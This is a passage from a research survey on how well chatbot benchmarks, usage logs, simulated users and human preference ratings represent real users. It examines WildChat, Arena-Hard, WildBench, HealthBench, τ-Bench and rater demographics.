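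Most of this traffic arrived after August 2024, and Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main comparison. The first release is cleaner but still repetitive. Suh and Chang removed 40% of its English conversations and 46% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M because they were duplicates, boilerplate prompts or texts that also appeared in other datasets. A count of a million conversations therefore overstates the amount of distinct use in either log.

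### How far the comparison can be trusted

Several features of the Copilot study could exaggerate the differences. Copilot was part of a search engine, which encourages lookups. Its data came only from the English interface, while almost half of WildChat's messages were in other languages. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone active before April 2024, which removed established Copilot users, who may have been more like WildChat's. All the Copilot data dates from 2024, when assistants could do much less than they can now.

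The user-level results for WildChat are less reliable than those for Copilot. Microsoft could follow people through logins and cookies, but Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each hashed address in WildChat as a user. This method counts a person who connects from home and a café as two users, and an office that shares an address as one. They removed addresses linked to many places or languages and those with more than 161 conversations, but such filters can't fully separate people. These errors may partly explain why frequent and occasional users looked so alike in WildChat.

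The results on task completion deserve the least weight. Two human annotators checked 300 WildChat conversations and agreed on 62% of them, a kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They often disagreed about chats with no real task, such as one where the user typed only "Hi". The labels for intent and subject are better supported, because the researchers based their instructions on earlier ones with which GPT-4 had reached kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 against human judgments. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain large gaps, such as the one in requests for text, but they could explain a difference of a point or two.

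### What open logs make possible

Despite these faults, outsiders can read the public logs, and no company offers them anything comparable. The conversations are real, their users agreed to publication, and WildChat alone covers 68 languages. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat isn't representative but consider it probably the best public dataset of its kind.

Researchers can use public logs to ask questions that the collectors never considered. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users over time and found that people settle into habitual phrasings within a few sessions. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the location field to extract one country's conversations, with a warning that they do not represent the nation. Public logs also help critics, since anyone can check Hicke and Tomlinson's count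 of templates in WildChat, whereas only Microsoft can inspect the data behind their Copilot results.

Open logs can also show uses that company reports leave out. Gupta and colleagues classified 10% of WildChat's English conversations as sexually explicit, and note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention such content. WildChat probably attracts more of it than ChatGPT does, so the 10% figure can't be taken as an estimate for the wider population.

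### Donated histories

Data donation could fill some of the gaps. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study in which participants used this right to get their ChatGPT histories and share them with researchers. They also answered questions about themselves, providing the demographic details that WildChat lacks. The conversations come from the product participants normally use, and most took place before they thought of donating them.

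However, donors select themselves. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) argues that donation changes where errors arise without removing them, and notes that some willing people never complete the process. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared participants who donated their chats, 237 users of the companion service Character.AI, with those who did not. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being and more intense use were less likely. A benchmark made from those chats could over-represent unhappy users.

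Selection was much weaker in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which asked 767 established ChatGPT users to share their histories from Prolific, a site for paid research studies. The 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who didn't, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But all 767 had already donated their ChatGPT histories, so the comparison cannot show who had refused that earlier request. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) acknowledges that payment did not make the four-country panel representative either.

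Donated logs are also harder to publish, because years of conversations linked to someone's age, country and job can identify that person far more easily than one anonymous chat can. Auditors would need such details to check whether a log is representative, but including them often makes the log unsafe to release.

One compromise would be to weight prompts from an open log to match the topic mix in a company's usage figures. Suh and Chang's experiments suggest that this would correct only part of the difference between the log and the company's own conversations. They trained a classifier to guess which dataset a conversation came from, using only the user's messages, in English. With seven datasets it was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. They then selected subsets of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same mix of topics, tasks and follow-up requests, and similar lengths. Matching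 them lowered accuracy on that pair only from 78.7% to 74.9%, so people on the two sites still wrote differently when they asked about the same things.

These differences can change test results. Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on WildChat and another on ShareGPT, then had each bring the same 100 school maths problems to two older assistants, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The task was hard because the simulated users had to reveal each problem in short messages. Qwen solved 9.6% of the problems and Llama 10.0% with the WildChat user, compared with 24.8% and 14.4% with the ShareGPT user. A developer who tested only with the WildChat user would have seen almost no difference between the assistants, but testing with the ShareGPT user would have led them to choose Qwen.

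## How do test builders turn raw prompts into benchmarks?

A log of a million conversations contains greetings, duplicates and text that nobody could answer, and running all of it through every new model would cost too much. Builders therefore cut it down, often to about a thousand prompts, and each cut changes whose requests remain. Builders who don't use logs write the prompts themselves, ask experts to write them, or have a language model play the user.

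Four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, show these choices clearly because their builders described them in detail. The benchmarks are now dated, and newer systems have replaced the models they first ranked. But builders still filter WildChat for new tests, including two from 2026 that appear below.

### Two early sets

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand for MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and humanities and social science. They wanted the questions to cover common uses but also to be challenging enough to reveal differences between models. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Few people need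 such a rewrite, but it tests whether a model follows instructions.

Maths and coding made up a quarter of MT-Bench, nearly twice the share of ChatGPT messages that involved programming, maths or data analysis in July 2024. MT-Bench had no separate category for health or everyday advice.

AlpacaEval came closer to ordinary requests. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that its 805 instructions represent what people typed into a web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and a model's score is its percentage of wins. The judge favored long answers, so the benchmark's default user was in effect someone who prefers them. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues added a statistical correction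 that estimates the result if both answers had the same length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

### From a million conversations to a thousand tasks

WildBench and Arena-Hard both started from logs of real users' conversations. Lin, Deng and colleagues (*WildBench*, 2024) kept about one WildChat conversation in a thousand. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) kept one Chatbot Arena prompt in 400 for Arena-Hard.

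| Step | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | About 1 million conversations | 200,000 prompts |
| Repetition | Drops very similar prompts, keeps one conversation per device | Drops duplicates |
| Language | English only | English only |
| Length | Prompts of 10 to 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), at most five turns | Single-turn conversations only |
| Content | Drops toxic conversations | Drops offensive content and personal information |
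| Difficulty | Drops tasks that three models all rate as easy | Keeps prompts with at least six of seven qualities |
| Balance | Follows WildChat's mix of task categories | Takes two prompts from each of 250 topics |
| Result | 1,024 tasks | 500 prompts |

Removing repetition protects a test from scripts and from the few enthusiasts who wrote most of WildChat's fiction. The limit of one conversation per device probably made WildBench more representative, although people who share a computer count as one person. However, dropping similar prompts erases information about how common a request is. If 1,000 people ask for a resignation letter and one asks for a business simulation that runs in a terminal, the test may end up with one prompt of each kind.

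The language filter probably removed the most people, since it excluded almost half of WildChat's messages from WildBench. Li and colleagues attribute Arena-Hard's lack of languages other than English to the languages they speak best.

Length limits mostly affect people who use an assistant like a search engine, as many Copilot users did. WildBench would leave out "Is ibuprofen ok with wine" because it has fewer than ten tokens. The upper limit excludes people who paste in a long contract, and the limit on turns excludes those who reach an answer through many small corrections. WildBench's default user writes a long, detailed brief, since the prompts it kept average 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval.

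Lin and colleagues removed toxic conversations because they wanted to measure ability, not content moderation. This excludes the sexual role-play common in WildChat. It may also exclude people who describe abuse or quote an insult they received.

The two tests selected for difficulty in different ways. WildBench dropped a task only if GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus all rated it easy or very easy. For Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, and a prompt needed at least six: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. When Li and colleagues had a weaker model label 75,000 Arena prompts for the same qualities, 17.9% had six or more.

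A question about who was US president in 1975 had four of the qualities, and "Yo, what up my brother" had none. A request for a letter of condolence would probably lack both problem-solving and technical accuracy, and a prompt that lacks two qualities fails. Arena-Hard also discarded whole topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five qualities, so it could drop a demanding question because other people's questions on the same topic were simple.

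Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities may favour technical prompts. According to Lin and colleagues, coding and debugging made up over 57% of Arena-Hard. Even if all programming, maths and data analysis on ChatGPT in July 2024 counted as coding, coding's share of Arena-Hard would be more than four times its share of ChatGPT use. Some of this excess was already in the Chatbot Arena prompts.

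To balance the remaining prompts, Arena-Hard gave every selected topic the same weight, however many people had asked about it. WildBench sampled 1,500 tasks so that its mix of categories resembled WildChat's. The mix of requests within each category still differed, because the easiest ones had already been removed. An auditor who compared only the categories would find coverage ratios close to 1 and not notice that these requests were missing. Human reviewers then cut the 1,500 tasks to 1,024, using summaries by GPT-4-Turbo. They were looking for nonsensical tasks, and a confused message from someone who writes poorly can look nonsensical.

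### Writing the scoring rules

For each WildBench task, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions, which people then reviewed. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient India. The checklist covers the essay's length, its poetic style and the references. Such a checklist works well for a user who states every requirement in the first message, but less well for one who finds out what they want by seeing a first attempt.

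In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based their scoring rules on users' later messages. If a user replied that an answer was impractical, for example, the rule would require a practical one. Their benchmark, ExpectBench, contains 12,000 WildChat conversations in nine languages. GPT-4o, the best of the six mostly small models tested, scored 2.72 out of 5. The score is low partly because every item comes from a conversation in which the first answer left the user wanting more. ExpectBench includes users whose first message left things out, but only if they replied, so it misses anyone who gave up after a bad answer.

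### Why builders want hard prompts

Asking two models about capital cities costs money and doesn't show which is better if both know every capital. Li and colleagues measured how well a benchmark distinguishes models using separability, the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 models, which form 190 pairs, Arena-Hard separated 80.5% of pairs, while two random samples of 500 Arena prompts separated 74.7% and 76.3%. The filters helped distinguish another 8 to 11 pairs.

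That is a small gain for such heavy filtering. In another comparison, AlpacaEval's simple instructions separated 83.2% of pairs, almost as many as Arena-Hard's 87.4%, while MT-Bench's challenging questions separated only 22.6%. AlpacaEval has ten times as many questions as MT-Bench, so a test's size probably matters at least as much as its difficulty.

Filtering made a bigger difference to how well the results matched the ranking by Chatbot Arena's human voters. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.95 for Arena-Hard, compared with 0.65 and 0.73 for the random samples. The random samples did worse even though they should best represent the wide range of questions the voters had asked. Perhaps the LLM judge disagreed with people more often about answers to simple prompts. If so, the filters made up for a weakness in the judge by removing the people who had asked simple questions,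 and a better judge would reduce the need for filtering.

Builders could also use more prompts. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 2,000 random prompts give confidence intervals half as wide as 500 do. Testing a model on Arena-Hard cost about $20 in 2024, so four times as many prompts would have cost about $80. The larger sample would distinguish between more models without excluding any users, though it would not correct a biased judge.

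Testing only on hard prompts also overstates how much a better model will help most people. Suppose two models both score 95 on the easy 80% of use, but score 60 and 40 on the hard 20%. A test of hard prompts shows a gap of 20 points, but the gap across all use is only 4. The test still ranks the models correctly, which may be all a developer needs when choosing between two versions of a model, but a clinic deciding whether to pay for the better one needs to know the gap across all use.

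A benchmark ranks models correctly only if they do equally well on the tasks it leaves out. On AlpacaEval, a version of the small model Llama-3-8B beat the much larger Llama-3-70B, 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model led, 60.4 to 53.9. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to both AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging method. The small model did about as well as the large one on WildBench's information-seeking and creative tasks, so people who mainly wanted facts or stories would have gained little from the larger model.

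Filtering for difficulty is therefore an efficient way to compare models that are close in ability, but it does not justify treating the score as a measure of how well an assistant serves its users. The benefit also shrinks as newer models get better at the hard prompts, while the benchmark still leaves out the users whose prompts were removed.

### Tests that experts write

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, relied on doctors instead of a chat log. Physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for its 5,000 conversations, about ten for each, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and its marks agree with physicians' about as well as physicians' marks agree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the 262 physicians involved have practised in 60 countries.

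A language model wrote most of the patient messages in HealthBench. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that physicians listed types of situation, which a model pipeline turned into conversations. The rest came from physicians who tried to provoke bad answers and from HealthSearchQA, Google's collection of common health searches. HealthBench's default user therefore mostly reflects how a model writes as a patient and what physicians think patients ask about.

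Doctors are well placed to decide which situations matter and what a safe answer must include, but they have a harder time inventing the way a frightened person words a question. The builders also filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and self-consistency. Real patients misremember doses and contradict themselves, so the self-consistency filter may remove conversations that resemble theirs.

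Artificial Analysis still uses HealthBench, and OpenAI published HealthBench results for its GPT-5 models in 2025. Those results also show how a builder can separate models without discarding the easier cases, by reporting scores on both the full test and a harder version. On the full test, gpt-5-thinking scored 67.2% and GPT-4o scored 32.0%. On HealthBench Hard, which uses challenging conversations, they scored 46.2% and 0%, so the gap grew from 35 to 46 points. The seven models compared ranked in the same order on both tests, but all were OpenAI's, and other companies' models might not keep the same order.

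Health tests can also start from real consultations. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses online ones from JD Health, a Chinese medical service. A language model drafts the scoring criteria from the original doctor's reply, and physicians revise any criteria that fit only that reply. The default user in this test is a customer of one Chinese platform. JD Health limits the length of doctors' messages, so the scoring rules also limit length. A detailed answer that would help a patient elsewhere could therefore lose marks.

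### Climate questions in tests and in life

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares 6,070 climate questions that people put to language models with the questions in ClimaQA, a climate benchmark. Half of the users' questions came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the other half from ClimateQ&A, a climate assistant for the French public. Language models had generated ClimaQA's 3,083 questions from textbooks. An LLM labelled each question by topic, intent (what the person wanted to do) and expected form of answer.

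The topics differed most. The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than in real users' questions. The benchmark contained almost nothing on climate policy or the move to clean energy, which real users often asked about.

The benchmark also differed from real use in intent and form. About 60% of its prompts asked for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users, who more often wanted advice or help with a piece of writing. The benchmark usually called for a short value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, while users wanted paragraphs and lists. These differences remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science, so the choice of topic does not fully explain them.

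Liu and colleagues point out that reference answers are hard to collect for real questions, which are often open-ended and depend on context. People who ask such questions lose out, such as a parent who wants help writing to the council about flooding.

The study covers one graduate-level benchmark, so it gives little evidence about tests from other sources. The chat logs' biases, described earlier, matter less here than they might, because the mix of topics was nearly the same in all three collections of real questions, with similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1, even though one collection came from a quite different population.

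### Language models that play the user

An agent is an assistant that acts through software, for example by cancelling an order. A fixed list of prompts tests agents poorly because a person's next message depends on what the agent has done, so builders often use a simulated user. In τ-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one model receives written instructions about what a customer wants and chats with the agent. The agent passes if it leaves the shop's or airline's database exactly as it should be and has given the customer all the information requested.

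Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first checked how much the choice of simulated user matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent for all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and in 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by about 3 points, so the exact size of the nearly 9-point gap is uncertain. Still, two companies could report quite different scores for the same agent if they used different models to play the customer.

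They then replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent failed every time to tasks it completed every time. Each person completed four of the 18 tasks. Most groups had about 40 people, but the group of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers aged 55 or over had only 22.

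In the table, simulation error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with these people and with simulated users at the same difficulty level.

| Group | Age | Success rate | Simulation error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
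| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details when the user spoke AAVE. Dialect may not be the only cause, because all the Standard American English speakers in the study were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

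Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users made hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. With American users, tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time, and tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Part of this pattern could be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and it will then seem easier when retried, even with the same simulated user. Chance results like this cannot explain why the error was larger for some groups than for others, since all the groups did tasks from the same pool.

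Simulated customers also behaved differently from people. They asked a question in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases such as "please" twice as often. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would spend more time on the agent's mistakes and less on helping it cope with misunderstandings.

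Some of those human errors may come from the experiment, because the participants were following written instructions about someone else's order. A real customer is less likely to forget which lamp they bought. The study also used only one agent, GPT-4o, which is now old, and covered only shopping in English. Newer agents may handle the ways people write better.

### Vague and uncooperative users

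Builders can instruct a model to play a difficult user. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* for RUT-Bench, which tests agents in 59 simulated software environments. They first had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 English WildChat conversations. It found that 22.6% departed from ideal behaviour, so difficult behaviour is common, at least in WildChat. The most common problem was underspecification, where the user leaves out something the assistant needs to know.

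Each of RUT-Bench's 234 tasks comes in seven versions. In one, the user is clear and cooperative. In the others, the user leaves out details, adds irrelevant ones, refers to options that don't exist, changes goals, makes contradictory demands, or is impatient and hostile. Language models wrote all the user messages, in English, so they may lack the odd phrasing of real people.

Of the 19 models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest overall success rate at 37.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 36.4%. Missing details lowered success rates the most. The average for the five leading commercial models fell from 42.9% with an ideal user to 23.5% with an underspecified request, but only to 38.1% when the user was impatient and 39.3% when the user changed goals. Yang and colleagues criticise models for stopping to ask the user to clarify instead of working out the missing detail from context, though in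 real life asking is often the right thing to do.

RUT-Bench's overall scores depend on the share of its tasks that involve a difficult user. It gives all seven versions equal weight, so that share is six sevenths. If the share were 22.6%, as in the WildChat sample, and the six kinds of difficulty were equally common, GPT-5.4 would score about 42.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 42.6%. Both would pass 40%, and the difference between them is too small to matter.

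RUT-Bench also suggests that vague prompts can separate strong models. With an ideal user, the five leading commercial models scored between 39.7% and 44.9%, a 5-point range that could easily be chance with 234 tasks. With underspecified requests, they scored between 17.5% and 28.6%, an 11-point range. Arena-Hard required an LLM judge to choose between two answers, which is difficult when nobody knows exactly what the user wanted. RUT-Bench checks whether the agent completed a task that the benchmark's builders had defined in advance, so even a vague request can be scored clearly.

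## Whose preferences decide which answer is better?

Many requests have no answer that a program can check, so people compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train and rank models, so the people choosing help define what counts as a good answer for everyone else.

### How votes become a score

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both, and learns which models wrote them only after voting.

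Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

If two assistants have equal strengths, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning a vote. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, and leaderboards usually rescale them so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Developers use the same formula to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Training raises the scores of answers that people chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The basic formula has no term for the voter, so each strength or score averages over whoever took part.

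Suppose model A writes short answers and model B writes long ones. Hurried readers pick A 80% of the time, and thorough readers pick B 80% of the time.

| Voters | Votes for A | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hurried | 80% | A leads by 241 points |
| 70% hurried, 30% thorough | 62% | A leads by 85 points |
| Half and half | 50% | Level |
| All thorough | 20% | B leads by 241 points |

With an even mix, the ratings suggest that the choice between the models hardly matters, although every voter has a strong taste.

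A single strength score for each model also can't represent circular preferences. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which Spanish-speaking voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1, each time by 80% to 20%. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same strength and predicts a 50–50 split in every comparison.

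Real votes also conflict. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They matched votes for one model over another with opposite votes on the same pair, and found that most decisive votes cancelled out (nearly two thirds in the abstract, 72% in the text). This doesn't prove that opposed groups of voters exist, because identical voters could produce the same result. If every voter had a 64% chance of picking model A over model B, 36 votes in 100 would go to B and cancel 36 of A's, so 72% would cancel out.

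Their comparison of languages is more informative. Ranking the models separately for each language spreads them much further apart than ranking them by random groups of votes or by type of task. However, a group needed only 50 votes to qualify, and 50 votes on up to 52 models can produce extreme ratings by chance. Preferences probably differ by language, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Who the raters are

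Early preference datasets relied on few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose them partly because their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies collect such data. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI's paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), lists 22% as Filipino and 22% as Bangladeshi. An accompanying satisfaction survey had 19 respondents, so each 22% may represent about four people. OpenAI published no such details for GPT-4.

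*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic sent priority tasks to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half of them, about 15 people, were Americans from the task website Mechanical Turk, and they usually supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons between answers in a given week.

More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and answers and ranked the answers for OpenAssistant, an open-source project. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a survey that only 270 of them answered. These respondents were overwhelmingly male but varied in education. The organisers recruited them through the chat service Discord and acknowledge that active contributors were more likely to reply.

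Arena's public data do not identify voters. The closest evidence is the language of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log from the same site. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 76.3% of a sample of 600 conversations were in English, and it puts the share of internet users who use English at 25.9%. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's voters tend to be people already interested in AI, who may be testing the models rather than doing a real task.

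Three later projects set out to recruit a wider range of people:

- For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers, including samples meant to match the American and British censuses. Each person rated up to four answers to their own prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".
- Meta's Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe, contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English.
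- HUMAINE comes from the recruitment site Prolific. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected 119,890 judgments of 28 models.

| Dataset | People | Countries | Recorded about raters | Who wrote the prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Philippines, Bangladesh, US and others | Gender, nationality, age and education, in a survey | Mostly OpenAI's customers, some raters |
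| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 115 | US and others | A survey, not linked to individual choices | Raters |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Worldwide | A survey with 270 replies | Volunteers |
| Arena | Unknown | Worldwide | No personal details in the public data | Voters |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, work and more | Raters |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender and ethnicity, among others | Researchers and raters |
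| HUMAINE | 23,404 | UK, US | Age, ethnicity, politics | Raters |

People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, which helps them judge the answers. But if older raters prefer one model, it may be because they asked about different things than younger raters did. Community Alignment can separate differences in preference from differences in topic because at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

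### How much age and country matter

HUMAINE is the largest of these studies to record who its raters are. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. Petrova and colleagues recruited separately for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons from each.

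Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups of raters. An AI model's advantage over its opponent, η, is the difference in their general strength plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^(−η), where a larger ν means more ties. They weighted the result to match census data.

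Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. The share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest.

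Some of this movement must be chance, since many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a few votes could move them several places. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so if chance explained all of it, the shifts by ethnicity should have been about as large as the shifts by age. A more serious problem is that people chose their own topics and the ranking did not adjust for this. Prolific also sells access to participants like these, which gives it an interest in showing that they matter.

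Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and came first among the oldest raters in both countries. A panel with too many young people might still have ranked it near the top but would have overrated Magistral Medium. HUMAINE has no breakdown by education or gender.

PRISM's rankings of 21 models vary by region. Llama-7B fell seven places when only raters in Asia were counted, and Mistral-7B rose seven when only raters in Africa were. These shifts are less reliable than HUMAINE's age differences because PRISM has far fewer raters per region than HUMAINE has per age group, and Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings.

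They also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited others. When all 100 were white, the choice suited non-white people worse than one made by a representative 100, but it suited the whole population slightly better, so a developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel.

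### When the answers are too alike

A diverse panel helps little if its members are choosing between nearly identical answers. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a survey in which 15,000 people, representative of five countries, chose between answers written to reflect different values. Some answers were more religious or traditional and others more secular, and some put security first while others stressed self-expression.

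People's preferences varied widely within every country, but almost all of the 21 language models in the study gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. In English, the models' range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone preferred the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model to the specially written ones.

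The usual way to collect preferences is to generate several answers at random. When the researchers generated four per prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. That share rose to 60% when they asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values. If a religious person wants a prayer but receives four secular condolence messages, they can pick the kindest, but the dataset won't record their preference for a prayer.

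This problem affects PRISM too. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's answers according to a chosen set of values, then tried four ways to teach a model those values. All four largely failed with the original answers and did better with more varied ones, so having diverse raters was not enough to make the dataset informative about values.

### What LLM judges inherit

LLM judges can pick up raters' tastes in two ways. Developers train the underlying models on human preferences, and evaluators choose judges that agree with human raters. Arena-Hard's builders, for example, treated agreement with Arena's voters as a sign of success. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human annotators and warns that all the annotators came from a North American pool.

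Preference votes may favor longer and more heavily formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes on compar:IA and estimates the effect of each measured feature while holding the model and the other features constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and an increase of one standard deviation in length with 8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 52.6%. But models differ consistently in style, so these small effects add up, and adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

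The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, since bold text can help a reader find the main point and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both.

LLM judges may favor formatted answers more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five LLM judges compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one plain answer and one with headings, bullets and bold text. The people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges strongly preferred it. With only two people, the margin of error is 13 points either way, so the result is only suggestive.

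There is better evidence that judges match some groups more closely than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. It compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score measures how much of the probability a judge assigns across the five-point scale would have to move, and how far, to match a group's ratings.

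The judges' ratings matched those of white and college-educated people best, and matched those of men and women equally well. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as judges, similarity averaged 0.047 higher for white than for Black raters, equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one point on the scale. Part of the gap is an artefact, because groups with fewer ratings have more jagged results, which are harder to match. When the researchers corrected for this, the gaps shrank but the order of the groups stayed the same for these models.

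Telling a model judge whom to represent can make it less similar to that group. When Occhipinti and colleagues asked instruction-trained models to answer as a Black person would, their similarity to Black raters fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half.

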